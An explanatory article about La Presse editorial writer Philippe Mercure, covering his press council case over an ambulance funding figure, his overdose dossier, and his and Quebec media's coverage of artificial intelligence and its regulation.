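# Philippe Mercure at La Presse: science reporting, editorials and artificial intelligence

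## From science and technology reporting to the editorial page

Philippe Mercure is an editorial writer (*éditorialiste*) at La Presse, a French-language daily newspaper in Montreal. Mercure reported on science and technology for the paper before joining its editorial page.

La Presse was founded in 1884 and no longer has a print edition. According to Knowledge's *La Presse (Canadian newspaper)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, it announced in September 2015 that it would stop printing on weekdays the following year, and its Saturday print edition lasted until 30 December 2017. It is now free on a tablet edition, a phone app and a website. In CQCD's *La Presse*, a profile on the website of Quebec's retail council, the paper describes itself as the largest independent French-language newsroom in North America.

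La Presse has been called "independent" only fairly recently. For decades it belonged to the Desmarais family's holding company, Power Corporation, and the owner was openly involved in senior appointments. In November 2016, André Desmarais, the company's president and co-chief executive, announced in a Power Corporation release (2016) that Pierre-Elliott Levasseur would become president of La Presse. In 2018 the paper moved to a non-profit trust, and the family promised $50 million before severing its ties. In McGill's *Experts*, the media researcher Errol Salamon described the new structure as a commitment to financial and editorial independence, but he wanted the newsroom's union to have a seat on the board so that employees would also have a voice in editorial decisions. Levasseur has stayed on under the new structure and will leave in March 2027 (White, 2026, *Le président de La Presse,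 Pierre-Elliott Levasseur, annonce son départ*).

On Quebec's central constitutional question, La Presse has long supported Canadian federalism, meaning that Quebec should remain a province of Canada. According to Knowledge, individual columnists are free to disagree. This is one practical difference between a column and an editorial.

### Reports, columns and editorials

A news report describes what happened and what the people involved say about it. A column (*chronique*) gives its author's personal view, usually in a regular slot. An editorial also gives an opinion, but it runs on the page where a newspaper takes positions.

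One event in March 2015 shows how different the first two can be. Pierre Karl Péladeau, a media magnate then running to lead the Parti Québécois, the province's main pro-independence party, had said in a debate that demography and immigration cost the party a riding every year. In La Presse, Martin Croteau (2015) recounts the next day in order. Péladeau's rivals criticized the remark, Péladeau defended it in the morning, and in the late afternoon he apologized on Facebook. Croteau quotes politicians from two other opposition parties and the premier, Philippe Couillard, who saw a drift towards "ethnic nationalism". He also reports that many of Péladeau's supporters regretted the apology. He leaves it to the people he quotes to say whether Péladeau was right. In a companion article, Croteau and Jasmin Lavoie put that question to a sociologist, Rachad Antonius, who answers that immigrants are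 not to blame for the independence movement's troubles and that French speakers' improved place in society explains much more.

Rima Elkouri's piece in the same issue, labelled "Chronique", immediately judges that Péladeau had repeated the mistake of Jacques Parizeau, the former premier who blamed "money and ethnic votes" for the defeat of the 1995 independence referendum. Elkouri cites studies that found immigrants' children vote much like other Quebecers, and the sociologist Claire Durand's analysis of 35 years of polls, which showed young people deserting the party even faster than the idea of sovereignty. She also argues that the remark was a strategic error even if it was accurate, because someone who hopes to rebuild a party has to bring people together.

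A column can contain a good deal of reporting, but the writer selects the facts to support a conclusion and puts a name to it. Editorials work the same way, and a former science reporter brings useful habits to them because opinion writers in Quebec are expected to support their claims with evidence. The Conseil de presse du Québec, which rules on public complaints about journalistic ethics, faulted a columnist for writing, without giving a source, that hospitals would hold 70% fewer people if everyone in the province were vaccinated. Under the ruling, summarized in the Conseil's *Même dans un texte d'opinion, il faut s'appuyer sur des faits*, opinion journalists may express a point of view but must support it with facts.

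Some outlets leave individual names off their editorials, which makes it clear that the view is the outlet's. When the Quebec news co-operative Pivot answered an essay by a La Presse executive in October 2026, its *ÉDITO : La presse doit être honnête* (2026) listed the co-operative itself as the author. Mercure's editorials in La Presse carry Mercure's name, so it is less clear whether they express the newspaper's view or the writer's own.

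Press council cases offer little evidence on whether Mercure's editorials express a voice he shares with La Presse. The complaint over one of them named both the writer and the newspaper, but this mainly shows who must answer for the text. The council treats other articles in the same way. For example, it blamed La Presse jointly with the journalist Suzanne Colpron for an inaccuracy in an article about a dispute in the village of Val-David.

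A signed editorial is probably best read as the writer's argument, made on a page that speaks for the paper. It is fair to cite Mercure for the argument in an editorial Mercure signed, and to say that La Presse took that position on its editorial page. It would be wrong to attribute the opinions in a colleague's column to Mercure, or to assume that everyone in the newsroom agrees with an editorial.

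A senior editorial writer or editor has run the page day to day. André Pratte was chief editorial writer in December 2013, when the Conseil de presse du Québec's *Nouvelles décisions du comité des plaintes* (2013) named him in a complaint about the use of a senator's photograph. François Cardinal later ran the page, and Policy Options introduces him as the page's editor. Cardinal has since become deputy publisher and vice-president for news, and in that post he leads the whole newsroom. He wrote the essay that Pivot was answering.

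### Mercure's move to the page

Moving from reporting to opinion is common in Quebec newspapers. Cardinal was a reporter and parliamentary correspondent before becoming a columnist and editor-in-chief, according to a biography published by the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association. Mercure started in a narrower specialty, science and technology.

Mercure moved from science and technology reporting to the editorial page, but when he did so is much less clear. His first byline, the order of the desks he worked on, his individual science reports and any announcement of the move remain untraced. The firmest evidence for the date is his editorial on private ambulance companies, which La Presse published on 3 March 2023. In *La commission d'appel du Conseil de presse infirme deux décisions*, the Conseil de presse du Québec calls him an *éditorialiste*. He had therefore changed jobs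 by that date, and may have done so well before.

Job titles in other documents may not show when Mercure moved to the editorial page. The council's first ruling on the same editorial, reported in Conseil de presse du Québec's *Une chronique de Mathieu Bock-Côté sur la mode genrée n'était pas discriminatoire*, uses both *journaliste* and *éditorialiste* for Mercure, a few lines apart. Both are correct, because editorial writers are journalists. A document that describes Mercure only as a journalist therefore doesn't prove that the move was still to come. A dated article from the science or technology desk would be better evidence.

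## Subjects and method of the editorials

"Dernière chance pour les ambulances" ("Last chance for ambulances"), published on 3 March 2023, helps to date Mercure's job title and is his only editorial outside artificial intelligence with a firm date and signature. It is about emergency health care and the public money that pays for it. One editorial is too little evidence to show which causes he favoured or whether he wrote about health more than any other subject. Maxime Séguin complained to the press council about one of the editorial's figures and won, then appealed because he thought La Presse had mishandled the correction.

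### Public money and closed books

In Quebec, Urgences-santé is a public ambulance service, while private companies that rely on provincial funding run others.

Quebec's system of prehospital services, meaning the care patients get before reaching a hospital, was already due for an overhaul when Mercure wrote about it. An advisory committee had finished its work on 30 June 2021 and recommended that the province adopt a policy on these services, according to a memorandum to cabinet (Gouvernement du Québec, 2022). The proposed policy covered the whole system and included several measures already under way.

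According to the Conseil de presse du Québec, Mercure used his editorial to denounce private companies "whose revenues come from the state" for not disclosing their financial statements. He wrote that they "refuse to open their books to the government" and that the bill came close to a billion dollars a year.

This criticism implies that a company that depends on public money should show the government its accounts. The council's published summaries cover only this criticism and the billion-dollar passage, so any further demand linked to the "last chance" in the title would be a guess.

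The province's budget shows what it pays for ambulances, but only the companies' accounts would show how much of that money goes to paramedics and vehicles and how much the owners keep. The billion dollars therefore gave readers a reason to care, but it wasn't evidence that the companies were hiding something.

A private company with many customers and real competitors can fairly argue that it owes a customer only the service, at the agreed price, and doesn't have to open its books. That argument is much weaker when the customer is the state and supplies the revenue, because the government then has to set a fair price without knowing the costs.

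Ambulance operators have instead emphasized the need for more money. In February 2024 the health minister, Christian Dubé, announced the province's first action plan for prehospital emergency services. In *Un plan sans ajout d'ambulances* (2024), the operators' association, the Corporation des services d'ambulance du Québec, welcomed the plan but called the investments clearly insufficient to improve response times and coverage across Quebec. It also pointed out that some of the money only confirmed temporary services that regions already had. The association was responding to the minister, not to Mercure, and the two positions are compatible. Quebec may well need more ambulances, but a request for more money gives the government more reason to ask how current funding is spent.

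### The complaint over the billion dollars

Séguin objected to how Mercure presented the sum. In a passage that opened with private companies, Mercure had written that "the bill" approached a billion dollars a year, which a reader would naturally take as the private companies' bill. The amount also included public services such as Urgences-santé and other spending, and Séguin wanted Mercure to specify that the billion was an estimate for all of it.

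On 4 April 2024, the Conseil de presse du Québec announced that its complaints committee had agreed with the complainant by five votes to one. The majority reasoned that Mercure needed to make clear that the billion also covered other services, because the editorial was about private companies that did not disclose their finances and the first sentence of the passage mentioned private companies. The committee classed the fault as incomplete information but did not dispute the billion as a figure for the whole system.

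The majority's view seems the better one. Readers could conclude that the whole sum went to private firms, which made the editorial's target look about twice as expensive as it was, and half a sentence would have prevented the misreading. The council's announcement leaves out the dissenting member's reasons. One possible defence is that the figure was right, Mercure never wrote that the firms received all of it, and an editorial has little room for a breakdown of the health budget.

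La Presse had already corrected the online version and published a notice on 2 November 2023. It replaced the billion with $600 million, a figure for the private companies alone, but didn't add the explanation Séguin wanted. The committee found the correction adequate and granted an absolution, meaning it upheld the complaint but didn't reprimand Mercure or the paper.

The committee also credited La Presse with acting as soon as it became aware of the error. But the correction came eight months after the editorial, and the file number, D2023-03-017, suggests that Séguin complained in March 2023, within weeks of publication. The complaint may have taken a long time to reach the newsroom, or the newsroom may have been slow to accept that there was an error.

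Séguin appealed only the absolution. Nobody contested the finding of incomplete information, so the appeal commission only had to decide whether the correction was good enough to spare Mercure and La Presse a reprimand. It wasn't, because the new number was also wrong; the private companies' bill was about $500 million.

On 9 January 2025 the Conseil de presse du Québec announced that the commission had annulled the absolution and blamed both the editorial writer and the newspaper, a decision that is final. The commission stressed that both had every opportunity to get the amount right once they knew of the problem. The figures were public, in the *Étude des crédits* (the documents for the yearly review of the health ministry's spending) among other places.

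In La Presse's defence, it did correct the piece, and the correction reduced an overstatement of up to half a billion dollars to about $100 million. A council that punishes imperfect corrections might also make newsrooms slower to offer any. Still, the commission's reasoning is hard to fault. Readers expect a corrected figure to have been checked, and this one was 20% too high, although anybody could look up the right number. La Presse could also have avoided the risk of a new figure by keeping the billion and explaining what it covered, as Séguin asked.

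The blame has no legal force. The council is a private non-profit body whose rulings cover every news outlet in Quebec, member or not, and its only sanction is moral. It did not fault Mercure's main charge, that the companies withhold their accounts. With $500 million a year involved, the case for disclosure is still strong. The error is embarrassing mostly because the editorial criticized the companies for keeping their finances from the government, yet misstated the part that was already public.

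### Fact and opinion before the council

The Conseil de presse du Québec gives opinion writers a lot of freedom. It rejected a reader's complaint that a column by Mathieu Bock-Côté in favour of gendered fashion discriminated against trans and non-binary people, noting the "great latitude" that a columnist has in presenting a point of view. That freedom does not extend to the facts behind an opinion, as the ruling on the unsourced vaccination figure showed.

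The Conseil de presse du Québec must first decide which parts of a text are fact when it assesses a claim of inaccuracy, as it explains in *Le Conseil de presse se prononce sur des plaintes de Catherine Dorion*. Dorion, a former member of Quebec's legislature, had complained about a column that reported a former aide's allegations of absenteeism against her. The council treated the allegations as the aide's personal perception and rejected the complaint. That seems generous, since a politician's attendance is something one can check.

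The Conseil de presse du Québec is stricter when an opinion has no factual basis. It censured Denise Bombardier and Le Journal de Montréal over a column claiming that crime is "racial above all" and results from immigrants' failure to integrate. The council found no concrete fact to support this and judged that it came from discriminatory prejudice.

In the same set of rulings in which it blamed Mercure, the appeal commission overturned a finding against Christian Rioux, Le Devoir's Paris correspondent. Rioux had linked the riots that followed the 2023 police killing of 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk to the failure of French immigration policy, and the complaints committee had found that his column encouraged prejudice. According to the Conseil de presse du Québec, the commission held that Rioux had started from verified facts about who took part in the riots, and that his conclusions about government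 policy were a personal opinion to which a columnist has a right.

The council cleared Rioux but ruled against Mercure, although Rioux's column was far more inflammatory than Mercure's editorial about ambulance companies' accounts. The council doesn't judge opinions by how moderate they are, so Mercure was free to call the companies' secrecy unacceptable, or even a scandal. But readers could check his claim about the size of their bill against the ministry's documents and find that it didn't match.

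The line between fact and opinion can be unclear. The two panels in Rioux's case read the same words and disagreed about whether they described events or insinuated something about a group of people. This ambiguity matters in columns about immigration, where writers make much of their argument through their choice of words. It does little to help Mercure, because his case depended on a dollar amount.

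The Conseil de presse du Québec has accepted that an outlet may make its wording more precise even where there was no error. It rejected a complaint about an article by Noovo Info, a television network's news service, which had changed a headline and described the old one as "imprecise". The council distinguished an imprecise statement from an inaccurate one. La Presse could similarly have added a note clarifying what the billion covered. The $600 million, however, was a new factual claim, and the paper had to get it right.

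### "L'épidémie invisible"

Less than three months before the ambulance editorial, La Presse published "L'épidémie invisible" ("The invisible epidemic"), a dossier (a package of linked articles) reporting on drug overdoses.

On 11 December 2022, La Presse ran pages from the dossier in its news section under the heading "Les visages de l'épidémie invisible" ("The faces of the invisible epidemic"), with at least one page under an individual's name. *Les drogues contaminées et les médicaments contrefaits frappent des Québécois* (2022), as the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction listed it in its daily news digest, gives the main finding that contaminated drugs and counterfeit medicines harm Quebecers of every age, region and background, some of whom die.

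This finding counters the common picture of overdose as a problem limited to a small group of people on the street. Counterfeit medicines matter here because a person can take one without knowing what is in it. Portraits suit this point well because a reader may remember a person who seems like a neighbour more easily than a death rate. But readers still need statistics to know how common each kind of case is.

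*Visibles invisibles les usages de drogues au croisement des regards* (Tremblay and Vadlamudy, 2023) opens an issue of an addiction journal by citing the "major report" that Mercure wrote for La Presse. Joël Tremblay is a professor at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, and Sandhia Vadlamudy heads the Quebec association of addiction workers. They write that overdoses kill more than one person a day in Quebec, more than road accidents do, but that the government spends a third as much on preventing overdoses as on road safety. They attribute the lower spending partly to moral judgement of drugs and the people who use them.

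Tremblay and Vadlamudy establish that Mercure wrote the report and that it concerned an epidemic under way in North America since 2016. Some of the numbers may come from the dossier, but they don't attribute them to Mercure, and the explanation in terms of moral judgement is their own.

It is unclear whether Mercure was already an editorial writer at the time. The report ran in the news section, but an editorial writer can take time away from the opinion page to do a long report.

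The dossier won a gold medal at the eighth Digital Publishing Awards, a Canadian competition. The competition's *2023 Winners / Lauréats* (2023) lists it under gold for best digital editorial package, together with a Radio-Canada project called "Sans toit mais pas dans la rue" ("Without a roof but not on the street"). In that category, "editorial" refers to journalism in general, a broader sense than on La Presse's opinion page, and the silver medal went to a Globe and Mail project on highways in British Columbia.

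The credits list Mercure, Maxime Jean and Sébastien Rodrigue without giving their roles. Jean alone also received an honourable mention for the dossier in the digital design category, so the design was presumably Jean's work. The Digital Publishing Awards gave a separate gold for columns to another La Presse journalist, Patrick Lagacé, so Mercure's medal, which he shared with two colleagues, was for reporting. It is his only confirmed award. A nomination at Canada's National Newspaper Awards remains unconfirmed.

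## Artificial intelligence as an editorial subject

Philippe Mercure was writing about artificial intelligence by October 2016, the year Quebec's newspapers began to cover it regularly. That month he wrote an article on Montreal's hopes of becoming an AI centre, and in 2018 he wrote another on AI and the justice system. None of his editorials on the subject has a confirmed title and date, so it is unclear what he has argued about regulating AI, which experts he relied on or whether he changed his mind.

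### Montreal as a future hub

"Montréal, future plaque tournante ?" ("Montreal, a future hub?") ran in La Presse+, the paper's tablet edition, on 26 October 2016. *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées* (Blottiere, 2022), a master's thesis at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, cites it as a typical example of how the press first presented AI. The background was the launch of Element AI, a Montreal company that admirers expected to become a Canadian Google.

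Blottiere pairs Mercure's article with one from March 2017 that ran in Le Devoir under the headline that there was no more time to wait. Blottiere describes both as examples of a discourse of promise, in which readers learn that the technology is moving fast, that other countries are competing for it and that Canada must therefore hurry. The word "hub" places Montreal at the centre of a worldwide development, provided that governments and investors support it. Blottiere hypothesizes that this focus on economic opportunity crowds out more basic questions about the technology.

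That's a reasonable criticism of the metaphor but a weak one of Mercure, because the passage doesn't discuss whom he interviewed or what doubts he raised. The title in Blottiere's bibliography also ends in a question mark, which the thesis leaves out when quoting the phrase. The question mark may not mean much, since a question in a headline can express real doubt or let a newspaper print a bold claim without committing to it.

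The two parts of the promise have held up differently. The first was that AI would matter a great deal. Blottiere was sceptical of the grander versions, writing that "strong" AI, roughly a machine with a general, humanlike mind, seemed a very uncertain prospect or a science-fiction myth even to the field's most influential researchers. Little more than a year later, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila, told members of Parliament that an AI as smart as a human might be only a few years away. The enthusiasts of 2016 now look closer to right about the technology than the thesis allowed.

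The other part was that Quebec would get rich from it, and the doubters had a better case here. In February 2022 a headline in Le Devoir called the province's AI strategy a failure. A month later La Presse's opinion section published a piece by Mahdi Khelfaoui about Quebec as an AI power, whose title warned against mistaking dreams for reality. Blottiere lists both articles.

Mercure's other article, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la justice* ("Artificial intelligence in the service of justice"), appeared in La Presse+ on 17 June 2018. AJC, a research project on technology and the courts, lists it among its press articles, so it probably dealt with the project or its field. The title presents AI as a help to the justice system, but editors often write headlines, so this one is poor evidence of how critical the article was.

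### How journalists covered AI before ChatGPT

The thesis is mostly about how journalists work and is based mainly on interviews. Blottiere did the research as part of Shaping AI, a project covering Canada, France, Germany and England. The Canadian team listed 60 people who had covered AI in traditional media between 2012 and 2021, approached the most visible and interviewed 14 of them online between June and September 2021. Half spoke French, and nine lived in Quebec. Most worked in business or technology journalism, and only one was a woman.

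The project also included a computer analysis of coverage in several newspapers, among them La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star. Blottiere left those results to a separate report and used press articles in the thesis mainly as illustrations. The thesis is therefore better evidence of how journalists understood their own work than of how La Presse compared with its competitors.

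Blottiere reconstructed five phases of coverage from the interviews. Journalists first covered the new possibilities of AI, then explained it to the public. Negative stories followed, then ethics became unavoidable, and finally people took AI for granted. The early enthusiasm faded partly because concrete results were slow to arrive. One interviewee admitted that the words "artificial intelligence" had been good for "mileage" even when the thing described wasn't really AI.

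Blottiere argues that technology and business reporters tended to follow the people promoting AI, in universities and government as well as companies. This was partly because AI is hard to understand, the news business was in financial trouble, and a reporter with little time will call the expert who can explain it. Blottiere asks whether journalists had come to depend on these experts, and recommends more investigative reporting on the money and power behind the technology.

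Yoshua Bengio is an example of why that dependence can be a problem. The press list on his website has more than a dozen items from La Presse between February 2017 and July 2020. One headline called Montreal a star of artificial intelligence, and another reported that the city would receive 40 million of the 125 million dollars Ottawa had promised. In January 2020 the paper named Bengio its science personality of the year. There were also warnings, such as an October 2017 headline that called for vigilance about "killer robots".

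The list gives no bylines, so none of these articles can be attributed to Mercure. It also lacks his 2018 article on justice, which weakly suggests that Bengio played little part in that one. The list includes a February 2017 headline from the technology site BetaKit with the phrase "Element AI's Yoshua Bengio". A reporter checking whether Montreal's AI boom was real could hardly avoid calling Bengio, who had a connection to the company at the centre of it. His opinion could still be right, but a good article needed to mention the connection and ask somebody else too.

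The interviews took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, a journalist could plausibly say that AI had become routine news, but that changed within months of the thesis.

### From promise to regulation

On 29 March 2023, less than four weeks after Mercure's ambulance editorial, Mila (2023) announced that Bengio had signed an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories, several hundred prominent people in AI and technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mila invited reporters to a question-and-answer session. Mercure was already writing editorials when the political argument over AI reached Quebec, so he could take a side in it.

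On 12 April, the official opposition's innovation critic met researchers from Mila at the Quebec minister's invitation. In CNW's *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation* (2023), he thanked the minister and the researchers and said the discussions had confirmed the need for a public, national debate on AI. He wanted the governing party, the Coalition avenir Québec, to let Quebecers hear for themselves what the development of the technology involved.

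The objection has some force. A meeting with experts can inform politicians, but voters can't judge the resulting policy if they never hear the arguments for it. The same month, the government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, an advisory body, to examine how the province should govern AI.

In Ottawa, Parliament was deciding whether to pass Bill C-27, which would have updated federal privacy law and begun to regulate some AI systems. paNOW's *With ‘superhuman’ artificial intelligence looming, Canada needs law now* (2024) reports that Bengio urged a House of Commons committee on 5 February 2024 to put a law in place immediately, even an imperfect one. He thought a "superhuman" intelligence could arrive within two decades, or possibly within a few years.

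Bengio's argument depends heavily on that timetable. If the technology moves faster than Parliament, waiting for a better bill may mean having no rules when they are first needed. One objection is that a bad law can be hard to repair, and may burden small companies while missing the most dangerous systems. Parliament never settled the matter, because the bill lapsed when the session ended in January 2025.

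The Logic reported that Evan Solomon, the next federal government's minister responsible for AI, planned new privacy legislation but would not reintroduce the earlier AI law. He said Canada needed "to empower our businesses" so they could stay competitive.

By then Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing an AI tool for research which could also act as a safeguard on other systems. His proposals had also become more specific. He argued that governments should set the rules, but that regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. He therefore wanted the law to require developers to pay for independent auditors or insurers to assess their products. These assessors would identify the risks and judge whether the company was doing enough about them.

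An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. An insurer has a better incentive, since it loses money when it underestimates a risk. That incentive works less well for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

Mercure's editorial on publicly funded ambulance companies gives little indication of what he would demand of an AI developer that lives on private investment.

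Ottawa stayed in contact with Bengio after dropping the old bill. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a press conference in Montreal alongside Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Three days later, a photograph of the three accompanied Van Dyk's (2026) report, *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»*, on new warnings from some of the best-known people in the field.

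### The charge of credulity

Some Quebecers thought the press was taking such warnings far too seriously. On the day of the press conference, Niquet (2026) opened a daily press review, *La littératie informatique déficiente des médias nuit à la couverture de l'IA*, with an angry post from the Substack newsletter jpdm. Its author accused the established media of *aplaventrisme* (Quebec French for grovelling) before the wild claims of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The author wrote that the big outlets had rushed to spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" the week before and had made no progress since 2023 in questioning what comes out of the American west coast.

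The passage that Niquet reproduces links to three Quebec examples. Two are articles from TVA Nouvelles and Le Devoir with headlines about whether AI could kill us all. The third, from the Quebecor outlet QUB, is about a researcher who left OpenAI and then Anthropic, and its headline includes the words "They are playing with our lives."

The accusation doesn't fit the QUB article well, because a researcher who quits a company and says it is endangering people isn't delivering the company's message. Talk of extinction may still flatter the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, as the post's author could argue, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Some of the warnings also come from outside the companies. Bengio runs a non-profit and wants the law to make the companies submit to outside inspections. Journalists should press him on his evidence, as they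 should anyone who predicts a catastrophe, but dismissing the subject as marketing would also be a failure of scrutiny.

The post has more in common with Blottiere's thesis than its tone suggests. Blottiere thought reporters had relied too much on insiders when covering AI as a source of prosperity, and the post makes a similar complaint now that coverage is about AI's dangers. The older complaint applies to Mercure's 2016 article, at least on Blottiere's reading. There is no good reason to apply the newer one to him, because none of the three Quebec examples comes from La Presse and the article on Montreal as a hub was about an economic hope.
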